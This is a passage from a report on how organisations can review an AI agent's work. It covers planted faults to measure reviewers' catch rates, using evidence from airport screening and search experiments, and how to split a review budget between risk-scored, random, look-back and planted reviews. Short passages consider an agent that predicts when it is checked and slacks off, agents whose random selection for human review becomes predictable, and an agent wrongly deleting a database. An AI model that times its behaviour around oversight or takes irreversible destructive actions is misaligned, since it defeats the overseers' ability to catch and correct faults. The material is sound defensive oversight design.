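Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help when they are spread through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did two sets of 250 ordinary searches, which contained a T 10% of the time and gave no feedback. One set also included 50 extra searches with feedback, either mixed in or inserted as a single burst. Some students did this set first and others did it second. Both arrangements raised the share of targets found in the ordinary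 searches, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

A second experiment, with 160 people, had two targets, T and O. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A third experiment tracked people's eye movements. Overall, they found 76% of targets with planting and 68% without, but they didn't inspect more of the display. They looked first at the shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target, which may explain why people in the second experiment improved only at finding Ts.

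In the fourth experiment, planting helped even when people got no feedback on the planted searches. People who got feedback found more targets overall (75% against 68%), but their advantage was no larger with planting than without it, so the two groups may have differed in skill. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because a planted target that nobody notices can't change anyone's idea of how common targets are.

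Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people examine every item independently. In Australian breast screening, a third reader settles disagreements. The researchers simulated this with students and invented images, 4% of which contained a target. In the alternative, only one person made the first reading of each image, and participants used the time saved to read extra images that always had a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images, since a real clinic couldn't hide them from its radiologists.

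In the first of two experiments, planting probably raised the hit rate, and there was weak evidence that it improved sensitivity. In the second, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, hits rose again but false alarms almost tripled, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the first readings in each experiment, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference.

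Extra false alarms are a serious problem in breast screening, where each one can mean further tests for a healthy woman. A false alarm about an agent's work may take only a few minutes to clear. In the earlier example of a reluctant reviewer, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would catch about 0.7 more faults a week and raise 135 more false alarms. At six minutes each, the extra false alarms would take 13.5 hours to clear, which is worthwhile only if the faults are serious.

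An organisation can plant faults to improve reviewers' detection or to measure it, but can't fully do both with the same faults. Planted faults should be frequent and similar to the faults people need to find if the aim is to improve detection, but rare enough not to change how people work if the aim is to measure it. Measurement is the safer reason to plant faults because the faults in an agent's work are so varied.

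### How many planted faults a measurement needs

If reviewers catch a share c of the planted faults, the number needed for a given margin of error, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / margin²

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 96. At six minutes each, these reviews take 9.6 hours, about a tenth of one week's budget in the running example. Replacing random reviews with them would let through less than 0.1 of an extra fault on average, while replacing reviews of the supplier invoices, 2% of which are faulty, would let through about 0.75. The time should therefore come from low-risk work.

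Halving the margin of error to 5 points takes 384 planted faults. The extra precision can matter when the catch rate is low. If reviewers catch 13 of the 96, the true catch rate could be from about 7% to 20%. The eight faults they found in 10,000 random reviews would then imply a fault rate between 0.4% and 1.2%.

If ten reviewers share 96 planted faults, each gets about ten, which gives a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points per person. The 96 faults are enough to judge the team, but ten per person is far too few to rank its members. Giving each reviewer 100 faults would use a full week's review budget, or about 2% of reviews if the organisation spread them over a year.

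The formula also assumes that the planted faults represent the real ones, but some faults are much harder to catch than others, as in *Looks Fine to Me*. If an organisation writes only four faults and shows each one 24 times, it will learn only how well people catch those four. Writing 24 faults and giving each to four reviewers is much better, although the true margin of error will still be wider than 10 points. Writing the faults may take longer than reviewing them.

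### Running the test

The planted faults should cover the kinds of harm the organisation cares about, in both short and long transcripts. Past incidents are a natural source, but those faults may be easier to spot than average because people noticed them. Faults found through a customer's complaint or a look-back are a useful addition because ordinary review missed them.

Planted faults should appear in reviewers' normal queue, because a separate test in which half the items are faulty will probably give too high a score. In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 students, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 56% when half the displays had a target and 40% when a tenth did. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other, so a short test with many faults could still help an organisation choose its reviewers.

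A planted fault must not be able to take effect. The safest method is to put it in a copy of a finished task and disconnect the copy from live tools, so that pressing "approve" only records the answer. If the copy comes from a task that is still waiting for review, the original has to go back into the queue. The organisation must also keep planted faults out of its fault-rate estimates and its monitor's training data.

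Reviewers should know that some faults are planted, but not which ones. They should respond to every fault in the same way, and the software should reveal a planted fault as soon as they report it, before they wake a colleague or warn a client. It should also alert them promptly when they miss one, but it shouldn't confirm every clean transcript, because that can teach them to expect no faults.

The remedy for a low score depends on where the misses occur. If they come late in a session, reviewers need a lighter load or more frequent changes of task. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study that used projected threats in this way. When the workload was high, screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes.

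If reviewers miss one kind of fault whatever the time of day, an automated check may work better. For example, a script that compares each refund with the original order will find wrong amounts more reliably than a person reading quickly, and it frees reviewers for other work.

A second reviewer is another option. Two reviewers who each catch 39% of faults would catch 63% between them if their misses were independent. But Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive. An organisation can check this by giving two reviewers the same 96 planted faults and counting how many both miss. If their misses were independent, that number would be about 36. If they both miss the same 50, the pair catches only 48%.

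Double reading also halves the number of tasks people can cover. With 1,000 reviews, two fully independent readers checking the same 500 random tasks would stop an average of 0.63 faults a week, while one reader per task checking 1,000 tasks would stop 0.78. A second reader therefore makes sense mainly for tasks such as deletions, which people already review every time and where a missed fault is very harmful.

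### How planted faults go wrong

Planted faults are often too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with projected threats from their own airport. After a correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a threat passing through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those inside bags. The airport's average hit rate for projected threats was 88%, and the researchers think such scores probably overstate how well screeners find real threats.

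Very easy faults also make the scores useless for comparing reviewers. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, nearly everyone did well, and the correlation between screeners' scores on odd and even days was only 0.33 over seven months. For 74 other screeners, who were tested on harder images of checked luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month.

A planted fault will look more natural in the middle of an agent's long, messy task than in a three-line one. Some should still go into short tasks, or reviewers may learn that short tasks are safe. Reviewers may also notice that planted faults always involve the same invented client or arrive on Mondays, and start looking for those signs instead of for harm. To check, the organisation can later show reviewers a mixture of real and planted faults and ask which are planted. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the organisation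 needs new planted faults. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

Reviewers can also lose trust in the test, especially if managers use it to punish people. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A reviewer who catches 50% of faults on average has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten planted ones, so in a team of ten equally good reviewers, one or two would look poor by luck alone. Reviewers who expect to be punished for such scores have good reason to flag everything or warn each other about the planted faults. Managers are also tempted to game the test if they are judged on the team's score, so someone else should choose the faults.

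## Dividing one review budget: a worked example

Once an organisation knows roughly how many faults its reviewers catch, it can compare uses of their time. The running example illustrates this over thirteen weeks. Every number about this organisation, its agent and its reviewers is invented.

### The agent's first 13 weeks

The agent does 10,000 tasks a week for 13 weeks, and people do 1,000 reviews. In weeks 1 and 2, while the agent is new, 1% of its tasks are faulty. The rate then falls to 0.2%. An update raises it to 0.8% in week 7, but someone fixes the cause by week 8 and the rate returns to 0.2%. In total, 480 of the 130,000 tasks are faulty. In week 10, an incident points to 400 past tasks of the same kind, 5% of which are faulty.

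An automated monitor gives every task a risk score, and the highest-scoring tenth of tasks contains 60% of the faults. Reviewers catch 50% of the faults they see, a higher rate than people achieved in several of the experiments with agents.

| Use of the reviews (invented numbers) | Reviews | Faults among them | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, steady running | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| At random, after the update | 1,000 | 8 | 4 |
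| At random, at launch | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| By risk score, steady running | 1,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Look-back after the incident | 400 | 20 | 10 |

The look-back catches 25 faults per 1,000 reviews, far more than any other use. If the organisation used all 13,000 reviews for random checks, it would catch only 24 of the 480 faults.

If a risk score worked equally well from the first day, reviewers using it would catch 30 faults a week at launch. But nobody yet has a record of this agent's faults to build or test a score with. Until they do, reviewers have to rely on simple rules, such as checking every deletion.

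The score's six-to-one advantage over random review is also a guess. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, measured a similar advantage in tests of an airline booking agent. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios and weighted each failure from 1 (a failed lookup) to 5 (an action that nobody could undo). With 50 trials, a method that learned from the scenarios' features and earlier results found 3.5 times as many weighted failures as spreading the trials evenly did. With 700 trials, it found only 1.2 times as many. The agent failed in at least a quarter of the evenly spread trials, so the method had plenty of failures to learn from. A monitor learning from 20 faults in 10,000 tasks may do much worse.

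Reviewers can check the look-back's 5% fault rate before committing all 400 reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether AI companies' staff understand research done with AI, calculates that 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure when 5% of the work fails. Reviewers who catch half the faults need about 90 audits for the same chance. If they review 90 of the 400 tasks and find no faults, the incident was probably less typical than it looked, and they can use most of the other 310 reviews elsewhere.

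### The yield of the last review

To divide the budget, the organisation should move reviews from one use to another whenever they would do more good there. Reviewers take the best cases in each use first, so the gain from moving reviews shrinks until the last review in each use yields the same benefit. If a use runs out of cases before then, as the look-back does after 400, reviewers finish it and the organisation divides the remaining reviews among the other uses by the same rule.

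Search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target, has the same rule. In *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), the best plan always puts the next unit of effort where the current rate of return is highest.

The yields in the table are averages, which can mislead. Suppose the 500 tasks with the highest scores contain 9 faults, and the next 500 contain 3. Reviewing all 1,000 catches six of these faults, but only 1.5 of those come from the lower half, a rate of 3 per 1,000 reviews. Random review at launch catches 5 per 1,000. Moving 100 reviews from the lower half in a steady week to random review in a launch week therefore gains 0.5 faults and loses 0.3, even though the top 1,000 tasks have a higher average yield, at 6 per 1,000. An organisation can do this by postponing training or holidays until after the launch, provided nobody exceeds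 their daily limit.

GAO faced this problem in a December 2012 report on tax audits. Audits by letter of people with incomes of at least $1 million brought in $47.20 for every dollar spent, while face-to-face audits of lower-income people who claimed a credit for low earners brought in $1.00. GAO calculated that moving about $124 million a year to the more productive kinds of audit could add $1 billion to the $5.5 billion that audits brought in. But the calculation assumed that each additional audit would bring in as much per dollar as the average one. The tax agency may already have been auditing the most promising returns first, and it didn't record which audits it chose last. GAO presented the shift only as a hypothetical example, and kept it below 8% of the audit budget partly because the agency couldn't quickly change its examiners' mix of skills. GAO recommended that the agency estimate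 what the last audits in each group cost and bring in.

An organisation can get the missing figure by recording each task's risk score alongside the result of its review. After a few months, it can see how many faults reviewers found in the lowest-scoring tasks they read. It should also count hours of review rather than the number of reviews, since a half-hour review has to do five times as much good as a six-minute one to be worth the time.

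Some faults are also easier for a reviewer to correct than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying the chance of an error by its seriousness and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the resources the review takes. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by this score selected almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. But about 102 of the wrong answers selected by score could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk.

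No humans reviewed the answers, and Park and colleagues set the scores for ease of correction themselves. Their method also left more of the serious errors unread, because those were often hard to correct. That would be a poor result if an agent were about to delete a database, because a reviewer can stop the deletion without knowing how to do the task properly.

### Stopping a fault or finding it later

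The look-back finds its ten faults after they have happened, while review by risk score can hold a task until someone approves it. The table counts faults found either way as "caught", but stopping a fault beforehand is worth more, especially when the harm can't be undone. The company can replace a parcel that an agent sent to the wrong address, but if the agent has emailed a client's data to a competitor, the company can only warn the client.

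Moving reviews to the look-back can still be worthwhile. Suppose that in an ordinary week, reviewers read the 780 tasks with the highest scores and use the other 220 reviews for different purposes. If 400 of those 780 reviews go to the look-back instead, reviewers let through about two faults they would have stopped, but find ten old ones. The move is worthwhile if finding a fault afterwards does at least a fifth as much good as stopping it. This is likely for wrong addresses but doubtful for leaked data, unless the leak is continuing.

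Random reviews also mostly find faults after the task is done, because holding randomly chosen tasks for review would delay sound work and could reveal to the agent which tasks people had picked. With 0.2% of tasks faulty, 200 random reviews find only one fault every five weeks, so there must be another reason to do them.

### What it is worth to find a cause early

The justification for random review is the repeats it can prevent. Suppose the agent has one more fault, in addition to those already counted, that occurs 20 times a week, always in tasks with low risk scores. Finding and fixing the cause at the end of week 1 instead of week 13 prevents 12 weeks of repeats, or 240 in total. That is ten times as many faults as random review would catch directly in the whole period. The fix prevents the same 240 repeats whether the reviewer stopped the first fault or read about it afterwards.

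A random sample may take weeks to find the fault. The formula for recurring faults gives the chance of finding it each week, and adding up the weeks that remain gives the average number of repeats prevented:

| Random reviews a week (invented numbers) | Chance of finding the fault in week 1 | Repeats prevented by the end of week 13 | Added by the last 100 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 107 | 107 |
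| 200 | 18% | 158 | 51 |
| 300 | 26% | 185 | 27 |
| 400 | 33% | 200 | 15 |

Each further 100 random reviews a week adds less benefit than the last, so the equal-benefit rule can set the random share. Taking 100 reviews a week from the lower half of the high-scoring tasks lets through 0.3 more faults a week, or 3.9 in 13 weeks. The organisation can only guess the chance that a hidden fault exists. If it is 10%, the first 100 random reviews a week prevent an average of 10.7 repeats, the next 100 prevent 5.1 and the third 100 prevent 2.7. The organisation should stop at 200, because 2.7 is less than 3.9. It should stop at 100 if the chance is 5% and at 300 if it is 20%, so even a rough guess is useful.

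The timing of reviews matters as much as their total number. Randomly reviewing 200 a week for 13 weeks uses 2,600 reviews and prevents 158 repeats. If the organisation does 2,000 of those reviews in weeks 1 and 2 and spreads the other 600 over the remaining weeks, the 2,600 reviews prevent 211 repeats. If it saves the 2,000 for weeks 12 and 13, the total falls to 75.

These figures assume that engineers repair a fault by the end of the week in which a reviewer first sees it. If the report waits four weeks for an engineer, the fault occurs another 80 times. An organisation that can't repair faults quickly may gain more by moving a few hours from review to repair.

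### Changing one assumption at a time

*The catch rate falls to 13.6%,* as it was for Anthropic's testers. Every yield in the first table drops by nearly three quarters, but the order stays the same. The random share still rises. When reviewers miss this much, a hidden fault can survive many reviews, so raising random reviews from 400 to 500 a week still prevents 16 repeats if the fault exists. The 100 high-scoring reviews they replace would stop only about one fault in 13 weeks. With a 10% chance of a hidden fault, the random share should go from 200 to about 500. But no division of the budget makes up for the lower catch rate. Reading the 780 highest-scoring tasks now stops 1.5 faults a week instead of 5.3, so the organisation should first find out why reviewers miss so much.

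*The score can miss a new kind of fault.* Suppose the update in week 7 adds 60 faults from one cause, all in tasks with low scores. Reviewing every task in the top tenth would catch none of them. With 200 random reviews, the chance of finding at least one during the week is 45%, and with 500 it is 78%. The organisation should move to about 500 random reviews without waiting for evidence from the monitor, because the monitor's records will look normal. *Comprehension Audits* similarly recommends choosing some audits at random to follow trends and using signs of risk to find rarer problems early.

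If the update doesn't raise the fault rate, moving 300 reviews from high-scoring tasks to random ones lets through about one additional fault and finds almost nothing. If the update does bring 60 hidden faults a week, the 300 random reviews raise by 33 percentage points the chance of finding the cause in time to prevent the next week's 60, which prevents about 20 faults on average. The move therefore prevents more faults than it lets through if more than about 1 update in 20 is this bad. For a type of change that has caused such faults much less often, such as a spelling correction, the organisation can keep its ordinary division of reviews.

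*The agent can predict when people check it.* The number of reviews then matters less than how the organisation chooses them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied US nursing homes, which get an unannounced inspection about once a year. Three quarters of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes reduced staffing and care just after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, and patients were more likely to die while staffing and care were reduced. In a model fitted to these data, making the timing unpredictable saved as many lives as 10% more inspections would, but it left the regulator with 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week, since some went longer without a visit.

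Air pollution monitoring has a similar weakness. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2025) describes air monitors that run on a predictable schedule, typically every third, sixth or twelfth day. Gandhi and colleagues cite satellite research that found violations on days when monitors were off.

An agent may have no comparable reason to slack, but AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. If agents can predict reviews, the organisation should move random reviews to the hours and kinds of task that reviewers have neglected, and read more work after it is finished. It shouldn't let agents make the random selection. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) gave agents a company policy of sending about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review at random. As its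 title states, inputs that agents share, or that follow a pattern, undermine their collective random choices.

*One rare fault outweighs all the others.* Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a customer database about once a year, and 50 tasks a week include a deletion that could do this. A small random sample would almost certainly miss the wrong deletion. Reviewing all 50 tasks before they run, at half an hour each, takes 25 hours a week, as long as 250 ordinary reviews. Dropping those 250 from the lower half of the high-scoring tasks lets about 39 more ordinary faults through in a year. At a catch rate of 50%, the deletion reviews are worthwhile if losing a database does at least 78 times as much harm as an ordinary fault, which it easily could.

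A severity scale can hide how much worse some faults are than others. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's weights stop at 5, so a method that uses them treats six failed lookups as worse than one irreversible action. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, but the harm to the company is far more than 10/7 times as bad. An organisation that multiplies fault rates by severity needs estimates of the actual harm.

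Even if reviewers checked every deletion, they would miss half the disasters. Keeping a tested backup or withholding the agent's permission to delete protects the customer every time. Anthropic's auto mode similarly has a category of actions that the monitor is designed never to approve, including sending secrets to outside services.

### A sample division

For 1,000 six-minute reviews a week, the organisation might start with this division:

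| Reviews a week (invented numbers) | Launch | Steady running | Week after an update | Week after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back through similar past tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| High-risk tasks, before they take effect | 200 | 780 | 480 | 380 |
| Random tasks, after they finish | 780 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Planted faults | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At launch, the organisation uses simple rules to choose the high-risk tasks. The column assumes the agent starts at its full 10,000 tasks a week. If it starts with 1,000, people can check nearly all of them before they take effect and use the continuous sampling plan to help decide when to reduce review. Before an update goes live, the organisation should also compare the old and new versions on stored tasks if it can. Reviewers are likely to find more new faults per hour by reading the differences than by doing anything in the third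 column.

Over the 13 weeks, reviewers catch about 80 of the 480 faults with this division, more than three times as many as with random review alone. They stop about 58 before they take effect and find 22 afterwards. The other 400 get through, so review can address them mainly by finding their causes.

The planted faults take two hours a week and total 100 after five weeks, which is enough to measure the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, to maintain their skills and interest.

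Reid and colleagues list several figures to watch alongside the planted faults, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time people spend on each item and how often they overrule the agent. For this example, signs that the division needs changing could include:

| Sign (invented numbers) | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Random reviews find three or more faults in five steady weeks | The fault rate has risen | Use the division for an update |
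| A random review finds a serious fault in a low-scoring task | The score is blind to that kind | Raise the random share to about 500 and search for similar tasks |
| The lower half of the high-scoring tasks yields no more faults per review than the random sample | The score can't rank those tasks | Move their reviews to the random sample |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the last 100 planted faults | People are tired, or some faults are too hard for them | Change the workload or the method of checking first |
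| A reviewer approves well over ten ordinary tasks an hour | The reviewer is skimming | Slow the queue |

The first sign will appear in about 8% of five-week periods if the agent's fault rate is still 0.2%, and in about 76% if the rate is 0.8%. A false alarm leads to only a week or two of heavier random review, so the organisation can reasonably act on the first sign. It should wait longer before reducing the random share, because reviewers will often find no faults in five weeks even when the fault rate has doubled.
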